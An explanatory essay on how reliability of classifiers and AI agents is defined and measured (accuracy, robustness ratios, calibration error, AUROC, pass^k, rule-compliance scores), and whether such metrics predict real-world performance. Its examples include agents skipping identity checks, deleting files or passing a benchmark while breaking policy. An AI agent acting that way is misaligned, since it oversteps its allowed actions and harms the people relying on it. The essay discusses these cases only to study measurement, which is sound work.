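# Do reliability metrics for machine learning predict real-world performance?

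## What reliability means and what is in dispute

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Makers of machine learning systems cannot observe that ability before a system goes into use, so they test the system and compute reliability metrics, which measure things like how often it answers correctly, how well it handles unfamiliar inputs, and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A hospital or regulator often has little other evidence when deciding whether to allow a system to be used. People disagree about how far these metrics justify that decision, partly because they use "reliability" to mean different things.

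### Basic terms

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A model that marks medical scans "tumour" or "no tumour", for example, is a classifier, because it sorts its inputs into fixed categories. To build it, developers collect scans that doctors have marked, set some aside as test data, and use the rest as training data. A training procedure adjusts the many numbers inside the model until its answers agree with the doctors' on most of the training scans. The developers then check the model on the test scans, since it could score perfectly on scans it had merely memorised. Its accuracy is the share of test scans it gets right.

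Test accuracy supports a forecast only about scans similar to the test scans. Statisticians define this similarity in terms of a distribution, which is all the inputs a source can produce and how often each kind occurs. A hospital's distribution depends on its scanners, patients and imaging habits, so a hospital with older patients and another maker's scanner has a different one. Such a difference between training data and later data is called a distribution shift. In *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) describe a model trained at one hospital to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. It did well on that hospital's data and significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

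Most classifiers also output a confidence, such as a 0.8% chance that a scan shows a tumour. A clinic can send a radiologist only the scans whose confidence is above some threshold, so an inaccurate confidence can do harm even when the model's yes-or-no answers are mostly right.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare systems. Benchmarks exist for image classifiers and for language models, the systems that generate text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might open a patient's file, run the tumour classifier, look up a treatment guideline and book an appointment. An agent can fail even when no single component has broken down. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure.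 The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it.

### The engineering definition and its blanks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the engineering definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter on terms, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". NIST is revising the framework. The White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). These deletions would not change the definition of reliability.

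NIST copied its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, which had adapted it from a 2015 IEC standard. Notes in the vocabulary allow the time interval to be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear, and list the conditions as including the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. An engineer buying a pump can specify all of this (so many litres a minute, for 10,000 hours, between 5 and 40 degrees, with a new seal every year), but each of these specifications requires a judgment when the product is a tumour classifier.

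The word "required" in the definition leaves open which errors matter most, and that depends on how a model is used. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans contain a tumour. One model finds 80 of the tumours, misses 20 and raises 400 false alarms, so it is right on 9,580 scans, an accuracy of 95.8%. A second model answers "no tumour" every time and is right on 9,900 scans, or 99%. The second model has the higher accuracy but is useless because it never finds a tumour. A clinic that uses the classifier as its first screen would probably require few missed tumours and tolerate the false alarms, while one that uses it as a second opinion might want the reverse. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and adds that measurement should account for some failures doing more harm than others. It could hardly be more specific, since it describes its framework as not tied to any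 sector or use.

The "given conditions" are equally open to interpretation. They might cover only the scanner that produced the training data, every scanner on the market, or even scanners not yet built. Researchers at Stanford University quoted NIST's definition in an article for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and asked what it means to perform as required and which circumstances are relevant.

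NIST defines robustness, a term related to reliability, as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC adapted that phrase from an earlier standard, which said "any" instead of "a variety of". No classifier could meet the older requirement. The newer one is achievable, but only after someone specifies which circumstances count. NIST makes this harder by extending robustness to uses that nobody anticipated at the start.

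The period over which a system should be reliable also has to be specified. A hospital's classifier does not wear out, but its performance can change when the hospital buys new scanners or changes its procedures, or when the vendor sends updates. Pan and colleagues conclude that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the intended users, inputs, tools and expected changes of context) and documented evidence. On their account, the evidence lapses when the system or its conditions change materially. They distinguish reliability, the chance of correct performance over repeated use, from capability, which average benchmark accuracy measures. They also count some correct outputs as failures, such as a right answer that a language model reached through unsound reasoning. Not everyone who runs a system would agree. For example, a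 tumour classifier that gets the diagnosis right by reading a mark that one hospital prints on its scans has so far done what the hospital asked. It can still be considered a failure because its success depends on a mark that other hospitals may not print.

Because the blanks have so many possible fillings, researchers divide reliability into facets, distinct properties that they can test one at a time. The CSET article covers five and illustrates them with a tumour classifier:

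- In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on new scans from the same kind of sensor that produced the training scans.
- Shift robustness is how much of its performance the model keeps on scans from other hospitals or other makers' sensors.
- Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to flag a scan that the model was not built to handle, such as one with a type of tumour absent from the training data.
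- Calibration is agreement between confidence and outcome. Of all the scans to which the model gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one.
- Adversarial robustness is how much performance survives when someone deliberately alters the image to mislead the model. This matters less in medical imaging than in, say, content moderation, where people have a motive to get past the filter.

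Work on agents adds consistency, which means giving the same result when a task is repeated under the same conditions. Researchers at Princeton University cited the same NIST definition when they sent the agency their findings on agents, so the engineering sense has carried over from classifiers to newer systems. The longer list is still incomplete. Saria and Subbaswamy regard robustness as too narrow to stand for reliability, partly because it leaves out misuse caused by poor documentation. For example, a hospital might use a robust classifier on the wrong kind of scan if the documentation doesn't say which scans it was built to read.

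### The same word in psychometrics

In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, "reliability" means the consistency of a test's results. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable in this sense because its error is always the same. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability similarly, as the extent to which the output of a measurement, test or model is repeatable, consistent and stable across users, occasions, conditions and instruments. The paper distinguishes reliability from validity, which is whether a measure reflects what its designer meant to measure. The scale lacks validity because it doesn't show a person's actual weight.

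Either kind of reliability can exist without the other. A benchmark that gives a tumour classifier 95.8% on every run is reliable as a test, however the classifier performs in a clinic. Conversely, a test with only 50 scans is an unreliable measure of a dependable classifier that is right on 90% of scans, because chance alone will typically move the score by about four percentage points from one sample of 50 to the next.

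Writers on AI easily switch between the two senses of reliability, and the standards do not prevent it. Alongside the engineering definition, ISO/IEC list a second one for cybersecurity, "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which falls somewhere between the engineering and psychometric senses. Consistency in agents also falls between them, since it applies the psychometrician's interest in repeatability to the system under test. An agent that makes the same mistake on every run is fully consistent, but it is not reliable in the engineering sense. The dispute about metrics is about reliability in this sense, which is whether the system does its job.

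### Two questions

Two questions run through the dispute, and the CSET article put both of them to policymakers.

(a) Does a good score on one measure imply good scores on the others?

(b) Do the measures predict results in use?

Stanford researchers reported that, in an experiment on more than 500 image classifiers, most changes to training improved one reliability measure at a time. They suggested that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might therefore not improve either. They advised against any single technical specification for reliability.

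Test theory distinguishes convergent validity from predictive validity. Coston and colleagues describe convergent validity as agreement between two measures of the same thing at one point in time, and predictive validity as a measure's success in forecasting a related later outcome. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment by the risk that the child will be removed from home. Researchers found that the score also identified children at higher risk of later emergency visits and hospital stays for injury.

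Question (b) is about predictive validity. Question (a) only loosely resembles a question about convergent validity, because calibration and adversarial robustness are supposed to be different properties. A low correlation between them doesn't count against either measure, but it does mean that a tester has to check both.

Neither a yes nor a no to (a) settles (b). Suppose first that the answer to (a) is yes, and all five scores of the tumour classifier rise and fall together. If every test uses data from one hospital's archive, the scores may agree because they share the same limitations, and none will measure what happens on another hospital's scanner or when radiologists stop reading the alerts. Coston and colleagues repeat a similar warning from earlier work on validity, that the measure used as a check may have the same limitations as the measure being checked.

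Even if the answer to (a) is no, the measures can together predict the result in the clinic well. For example, if five facets are statistically independent with equal spread, and the clinical result is their sum, then each facet has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the result, and the five together determine it completely.

This weakens the inference from the Stanford experiment to real-world performance. The independence of the measured properties does show that improving one will not by itself improve the others. But an improvement helps in the clinic only if clinical results depend on the property that improved, and comparing test scores with one another cannot show whether they do. The researchers wrote "might", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

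Inferring a correlation from a chain of imperfect ones is no safer. If accuracy correlates at 0.7 with shift robustness, and shift robustness correlates at 0.7 with results in use, the correlation between accuracy and results in use can still be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A single counterexample is enough to prove mathematically that one property does not guarantee another. To find out how often such counterexamples occur among the models people build, researchers have to train or collect many models and score each on several measures. These experiments answer (a) directly for the models and data they cover. They answer (b) only to the extent that one of the test sets represents real-world use well, for example scans from a hospital that contributed no training data.

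An agent's 90% success rate can mean that every task fails one time in ten, or that nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails. Repeating each task lets users distinguish these cases, which the average alone does not. But the runs still take place on a benchmark, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation. They are attractive partly because they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money. In August 2026 the agency released a second draft, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes as a way for organisations to build assessments around their own goals and a system's real-world impact. Guidance in NIST's *Measure* also states that organisations should document the risks and characteristics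 that they will not or cannot measure.

Trials with users come closer to (b). Researchers can give the classifier to some radiologists and not others, then compare the diagnoses. A careful trial has what Coston and colleagues call internal validity, meaning that its claims hold for the setting of the study. It has external validity if they also hold for an ordinary clinic on a busy day. Researchers can address external validity by choosing tasks that match the work in the field, recruiting participants similar to the people who do that work, and comparing how people behave in the study with how they behave on the job.

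Records from deployed systems contain actual outcomes, but they usually omit how much the system was used. Twelve missed tumours would be a serious problem in 1,000 scans but may be an excellent result in a million, so the count alone is not enough to judge reliability. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify the causes of failure and decline to compute rates from them. Records that also count scans, hours or tool calls do give a failure rate. That rate is evidence on (b) only if someone also kept the test scores of the version in use, and did so for enough systems to show whether those with better scores failed less often.

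## How each facet of reliability is measured

Nearly every reliability measure is calculated from a table in which each row holds one test item, the system's answer, the right answer and, for most classifiers, a confidence score. For agents, testers add columns for the run number, the tools the agent called and the cost of the run. Each measure uses a formula to reduce the table to a single number. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

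Two papers supply most of the formulas. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) defines five properties for the Stanford experiment on more than 500 image classifiers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures for agents, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Both teams intended every score to run from 0 to 1 (best).

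### Accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test items. Corso and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model ranks the right class first. One of their tasks is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and a model that ranks the right species second out of 182 gets no credit.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, which is why the classifier that never finds a tumour scored higher in the earlier example. Recall and precision measure missed tumours and false alarms separately. Recall is the share of actual tumours that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are tumours. The useful classifier found 80 of 100 tumours and raised 400 false alarms. Its recall is therefore 80%, compared with zero for the classifier that always answers "no tumour", and its precision is 80/480, or about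 17%.

Errors in a test's answer key also make accuracy scores misleading. Corso and colleagues cite estimates that 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of test images, are wrong, as are about 10% of those in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. A classifier that was right about every picture would score about 94% on a test with ImageNet's error rate. Agent benchmarks have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Errors in the answer key also distort measures of confidence, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

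### Robustness

Corso and colleagues define shift robustness as a ratio:

shift robustness = accuracy on shifted data / in-distribution accuracy

The ratio is computed for three shifts and the results are averaged. In the cancer task, for example, the training images come from three hospitals. Two of the shifted test sets come from two other hospitals, and the third contains images slightly degraded by software.

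The division is meant to separate robustness from accuracy, so a mediocre model can still score 1 if its accuracy doesn't drop. But the ratio can also favor a model that is less accurate on both familiar and new data. Suppose one classifier is right on 90% of familiar scans and 72% of scans from a new hospital, which gives a robustness of 72/90 = 0.80. Another is right on 80% and 68%, which gives 68/80 = 0.85. A buyer at the new hospital needs only the accuracies there, 72% and 68%. The ratio is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models less sensitive to a change of hospital.

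Some researchers prefer a measure called effective robustness. In a plot of many models, accuracy under a shift often rises in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy, and effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line. Suppose the line predicts 74% under the shift for the classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy, and 62% for the one with 80%. If they actually score 72% and 68%, their effective robustness is −2 and +6 percentage points. The measure still favours the less accurate classifier, but it shows that this classifier does better under the shift than others of similar in-distribution accuracy. However, the result depends on which other models are in the plot, and some tasks have no clear line.

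Corso and colleagues averaged over shifts instead of taking the worst one, reasoning that a high-scoring model should do well on all three. That seems to me a reason to take the worst one, since ratios of 1, 1 and 0.4 have the same average as three ratios of 0.8.

 The worst case would be 0.4 for one model and 0.8 for the other.

Rabanser and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for agents and test three disturbances. They make tools time out or return errors, they change the environment by renaming fields or altering date formats, and they reword the user's request without changing its meaning. They also cap each ratio at 1, so an agent cannot get extra credit for happening to do better under a disturbance. If a disturbance makes no difference, chance will still push some measured ratios above 1 and some below. The cap lowers only the high ones, so the average comes out slightly under 1.

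Adversarial robustness is accuracy under attack divided by in-distribution accuracy. Corso and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each colour value in an image by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, and ran four attack methods from a standard test suite. They attacked only in-distribution images, so that distribution shift would not add to the loss of accuracy. The score is best read as an upper limit, because an attacker with a better method or more freedom to alter the image could push accuracy lower.

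### Calibration and discrimination

In tests of calibration, confidence usually means the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten answers, each with a confidence of 70%, which are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. Calibration has to be measured over a group of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong.

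The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as the average gap between a predicted probability and the actual frequency among inputs with that prediction. Since a model rarely gives exactly the same confidence many times, testers sort the answers into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compute:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

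Lower ECE is better, but a classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 scans. The flat classifier always states 80% confidence, while the graded classifier states 99% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. All the flat classifier's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. For the graded classifier, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.01 for the 80 right answers and 0.60 for the 20 wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128.

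The flat classifier is perfect by this measure, but its confidence doesn't help a radiologist choose which scans to check. With the graded classifier, she could catch all 20 errors by checking every scan with confidence below 90%. The graded classifier has a property the flat one lacks, called discrimination.

Testers measure discrimination by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC. The curve shows, for every possible confidence threshold, what share of the correct answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

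AUROC = share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half

The graded classifier has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so its AUROC is 1. Every pair from the flat classifier is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidences. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print would give the flat classifier 0, because it counts only pairs in which the correct answer has strictly higher confidence.

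AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. It also covers all thresholds, including ones that no clinic would use. It is undefined for a system that made no errors in the test, because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect predictions to compare.

Poor calibration is usually the easier of the two faults to fix. A developer could make the graded classifier perfectly calibrated on these scans by replacing its 99% with 100% and its 60% with 0%. In practice, developers often use temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities and does not change its answers. Such adjustments cannot help the flat classifier, because they would change every confidence to the same new value.

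ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a tester put all the graded classifier's answers into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.912 and the accuracy 0.80, for an ECE of 0.112 instead of 0.128. The slight underconfidence on correct answers would cancel part of the overconfidence on wrong ones. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists sensitivity to the number of bins and a built-in bias among the method's known faults.

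Calibration errors can also cancel out between groups of patients. If a model states 80% confidence on every scan, and is right on 90% of scans from one scanner and 70% of an equal number from another, its ECE is 0 even though it is underconfident on the first scanner and overconfident on the second. Lane describes a diagram that reveals such cases by splitting each bin into groups with different accuracy, but it requires the input data.

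A model can get a perfect ECE without looking at its input. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes a similar point and concludes that ECE conflates calibration with discrimination, though it would be more accurate to say that ECE doesn't measure discrimination. The cat model is calibrated, but calibration doesn't show whether a model can tell cats from anything else.

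High accuracy makes a low ECE even easier to achieve. A model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02, a case that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes as deceptive. In a clinic, the 2% of answers that are wrong would also have 100% confidence.

Published calibration scores are hard to compare because researchers convert ECE to a 0–1 scale in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues subtract ECE from 1, which would give the graded classifier a score of 0.872. Corso and colleagues first divide ECE by 0.5 (the ECE of a two-class model that is always certain but right half the time), which would give 0.744. Their method gives a negative score to any model with an ECE above 0.5.

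The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The flat classifier scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The graded classifier scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so it ranks above the flat classifier, the reverse of their ranking by ECE.

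| | Flat classifier | Graded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.128 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.072 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends splitting such scores into a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part reflects how well the confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The flat classifier's 0.16 is all refinement and the graded classifier's 0.072 is all calibration, so a developer can use the split to see which fault to work on.

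The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve measures, which include it, as independent of raw accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.0099, far better than the graded classifier, even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection also uses AUROC, but each pair has one familiar input and one foreign input. A detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the familiar input has the higher score. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence in its top prediction as the score, on the assumption that the classifier is more confident about inputs like its training data.

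Corso and colleagues averaged the results of four detectors on each model because the detectors often disagreed. They reasoned that a model that does well with several detectors is probably well suited to detection in general. The average helps compare training methods, but a hospital would install only one detector. If that detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and the other three have 0.65, the average is 0.725, far below the AUROC of the detector the hospital uses.

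The choice of foreign inputs matters even more. For the model that identifies wild animals, they included tissue slides, satellite images and random noise. A camera in a forest is more likely to photograph a species missing from the training data, and that photo would look much more like a familiar input. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their test inputs may not be the ones a user would want the system to flag.

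### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness. Two measures describe what happens over k runs of the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then:

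pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a single run, pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate. pass@k came from code generation, where a programmer can run several attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another.

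Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of runs on a set of four tasks. One, a specialist, always solves three of the tasks and never solves the fourth. The other, a generalist, solves each task three times in four. The specialist's pass^3 and pass@3 are both 0.75, because repeating a task never changes its result. The generalist's pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 0.42, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. A programmer who can test attempts and discard the failures should prefer the generalist. An airline would probably prefer the specialist, since it can send the fourth kind of request to its staff.

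Testers do not know p and have to estimate both measures from n runs with c successes. Yao and colleagues give these formulas, where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n:

pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Twenty runs form 1,140 groups of three. If 15 of the runs succeed, 455 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.40. Ten contain only failures, so pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 0.99.

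Substituting c/n for p is a biased alternative, which here would give 0.42 and 0.98. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that it overstates pass^k on average, because chance variation in c/n raises the average of its k-th power. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that it understates pass@k. The bias is large when there are few runs. For a task with a true success rate of 75%, this method gives an average pass^3 estimate of 0.52 from four runs, while the true value is 0.42.

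Milletarì and Kundu also point out that testers must compute these measures for each task and then average the results. The specialist and the generalist have the same overall success rate, so a tester who cubed that rate would report a pass^3 of 0.42 for both and miss the difference between them. Extra runs also don't make up for a small set of tasks, since they don't measure performance on tasks outside the set.

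The formulas also assume that runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside state unchanged. If an agent refunds an order on its first run and nobody resets the database, the second run is a different task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that runs can also share a hidden cause, such as the state of a cache. If an agent always succeeds on three days out of four and always fails on the other, three runs on a randomly chosen day have a 75% chance of all succeeding, but the formula for independent runs gives 42%.

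Many researchers avoid these difficulties by not repeating runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that papers commonly report only pass@1, often from a single run, which gives no information about consistency.

Both measures depend on what counts as a success. In τ-bench, a run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, where a run must have exactly the required effects, with no wrong additional ones, and system errors count as failures.

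Rabanser and colleagues instead measure outcome consistency, which treats reliable failure the same as reliable success. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, and average over tasks. The score is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The specialist scores 1 and the generalist scores 0.25.

This measure is too high on average when each task is run only a few times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With five runs, the generalist would score 0.40 on average instead of its true score of 0.25, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0. The measure also depends on accuracy. If the generalist's success rate rose from 75% to 90% on every task, its true score would rise from 0.25 to 0.64.

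The remaining consistency measures concern how an agent reaches its result. One compares how often each type of action occurs across runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Resource consistency falls as costs, times or numbers of tool calls vary more from run to run. If the standard deviation of each is half its average, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Auditors and budget holders may care about these measures, but a brainstorming tool should not follow the same steps every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out measures that conflict with a system's purpose.

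### Rule compliance and severity of harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a set of rules. An agent can break a rule and still finish its task. In their example, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. No harm resulted, but someone who guessed a reference could also change a booking without an identity check.

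They measure harm only over the tasks with a violation. Each of these gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation, and the harm score is 1 minus the average severity. They then combine the two:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Pan and colleagues use the same product as a simple measure of risk. They warn that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

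The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so it can hide rare but severe violations. An agent that permanently deletes important files in 10 of 1,000 tasks has a violation rate of 0.01 and an average severity of 1, so its score is 0.99. An agent that skips a minor confirmation in 40 of 1,000 tasks has a violation rate of 0.04 and an average severity of 0.25, so its score is also 0.99. One deletion counts the same as four skipped confirmations, though few organisations would consider them equally bad.

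The harm score can also get worse when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits nine minor violations and one severe one. Its average severity is 0.325 and its harm score is 0.675. If developers eliminate the nine minor violations, the harm score drops to 0. The compliance and harm scores therefore make sense only when read together, preferably with a count of the severe violations.

Both scores also depend on a language model, which Rabanser and colleagues used to judge whether an agent broke a rule and how serious the breach was. They list the judge's reliability among the limitations of their work.

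### The two lists compared

| | Corso and colleagues (classifiers) | Rabanser and colleagues (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One of five properties | Reported separately |
| Changed conditions | Accuracy ratio over three shifts | Capped accuracy ratios for faults, changed formats and reworded requests |
| Deliberate attacks | Accuracy ratio | Not measured |
| Confidence | ECE | ECE, AUROC and Brier score |
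| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC over four detectors | Not measured |
| Repeated runs | Not measured | Outcomes, actions and costs |
| Rule-breaking and harm | Not measured | Measured, but outside the overall score |

Some differences in the metrics come from differences in the systems. A typical image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so there is little reason to measure its consistency. It also takes no actions, and the harm from a wrong label depends on what people do with it. An agent can issue refunds or delete files, so its reliability metrics need to include harm.

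Other omissions are harder to justify by the type of system. The list for classifiers includes no measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the flat classifier would get a perfect score for its confidence. The list for agents leaves out deliberate attacks, although an agent that reads web pages and emails can encounter text written to mislead it. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their measures to natural variation and accidental faults. They also exclude availability and maintainability, which they regard as properties of the surrounding infrastructure. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover fairness, privacy or interpretability, and they set no target values because acceptable failure rates vary widely between uses.

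Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of the agent list to distinguish reliability from capability. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Readers need to look at accuracy as well as reliability, because an agent that fails every task and always reports 0% confidence would get perfect scores for outcome consistency, calibration and the Brier score.

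A more recent list by Pan and colleagues keeps the four dimensions for agents and adds two. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. Both matter most for systems that retain memory or change things outside themselves.

The formulas in the two older lists count test items or runs rather than time, although the engineering definition of reliability requires "a given time interval". Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify what that definition requires for agents, and they present their measures as a substitute until researchers can.

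### A single score

Both groups also combine their measures into one number. Corso and colleagues take a weighted average of the five properties, with equal weights in their own analysis. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability.

A single score lets a researcher with 500 models sort them. If it covers several properties, it also discourages developers from improving one at the expense of the rest. Many applications need a system to do well on all of these properties at once. The weights can vary by application, so a score for content filters could give adversarial robustness more weight than a score for tumour classifiers does.

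The main objection to averaging is that a strong property offsets a weak one in the score, but often not in use. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as a model with five scores of 0.74. If the 0.1 is for adversarial robustness, the first model may be the better choice for a hospital but a bad one for a content filter. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their average loses this detail and call it one tool among others. Using the lowest score would separate the models (0.1 and 0.74) but ignore any improvement in the other four properties. A geometric mean is a compromise, and gives 0.58 and 0.74.

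An average also mixes scales that are not equivalent. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, but an accuracy of 0.5 may be a respectable result for a classifier choosing among 182 species, since random guessing would get about 0.005.

Ratios cause a worse problem, because a model can improve and still get a lower combined score. A classifier with an accuracy of 80% in-distribution, 68% under a shift and 40% under attack has scores of 0.80, 0.85 (68/80) and 0.50 (40/80), which add up to 2.15. If developers raise its in-distribution accuracy to 90% and the other two accuracies stay the same, the scores become 0.90, 0.76 and 0.44, and the total falls to 2.10.

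Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average because the failures that matter most are rare. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would lose at most 0.0025 from its overall score, and a slight gain in consistency would offset that loss. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so improvements elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

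Their argument applies to other measures too. A content filter with an adversarial robustness of 0.1 is unfit for use however well calibrated it is, and an unattended agent may need a minimum pass^k as much as a minimum level of safety. A combined score is reasonable for comparing training methods across hundreds of models. When deciding whether to use one system, it makes more sense to set a minimum for each measure the use depends on.

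## Theory: why one good score need not bring another

A good score on one measure does not generally guarantee good scores on the others, which is a reason to set separate minimums. A test checks only certain properties on certain inputs, and training can leave the rest of the model's behavior to chance. A good score carries over to new conditions under certain assumptions, but these are hard to check before a system is in use.

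### Two classifiers that tie

Suppose developers train two tumour classifiers on scans from a few hospitals. The first relies on how the tissue looks and is right on 95% of scans at any hospital. The second relies on a mark that one scanner prints in the corner of its images. The training hospitals send most suspicious cases to that scanner, so the second classifier is also right on 95% of their scans. At other hospitals the mark has nothing to do with tumours, and the second classifier is right half the time.

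On 1,000 test scans from the training hospitals, each classifier gets about 950 right, give or take 7 by chance. If both always state 95% confidence, both have an ECE of about 0. At a new hospital, the tissue classifier's accuracy and ECE stay the same, but the mark classifier's accuracy falls to 50% and its ECE rises to 0.45.

A model can also mix the two clues. If their errors are unrelated, the clues disagree on 9.5% of the training hospitals' scans, and each is right in half of those cases. Suppose a model follows the tissue in a share w of the disagreements and the mark in the rest. Its accuracy at the training hospitals is 95% whatever w is, but elsewhere:

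accuracy = 50% + 45% × w

So models with the same test score can have anywhere from 50% to 95% accuracy in use. Training rewards accuracy on the training scans, so it gives no reason to prefer one value of w to another.

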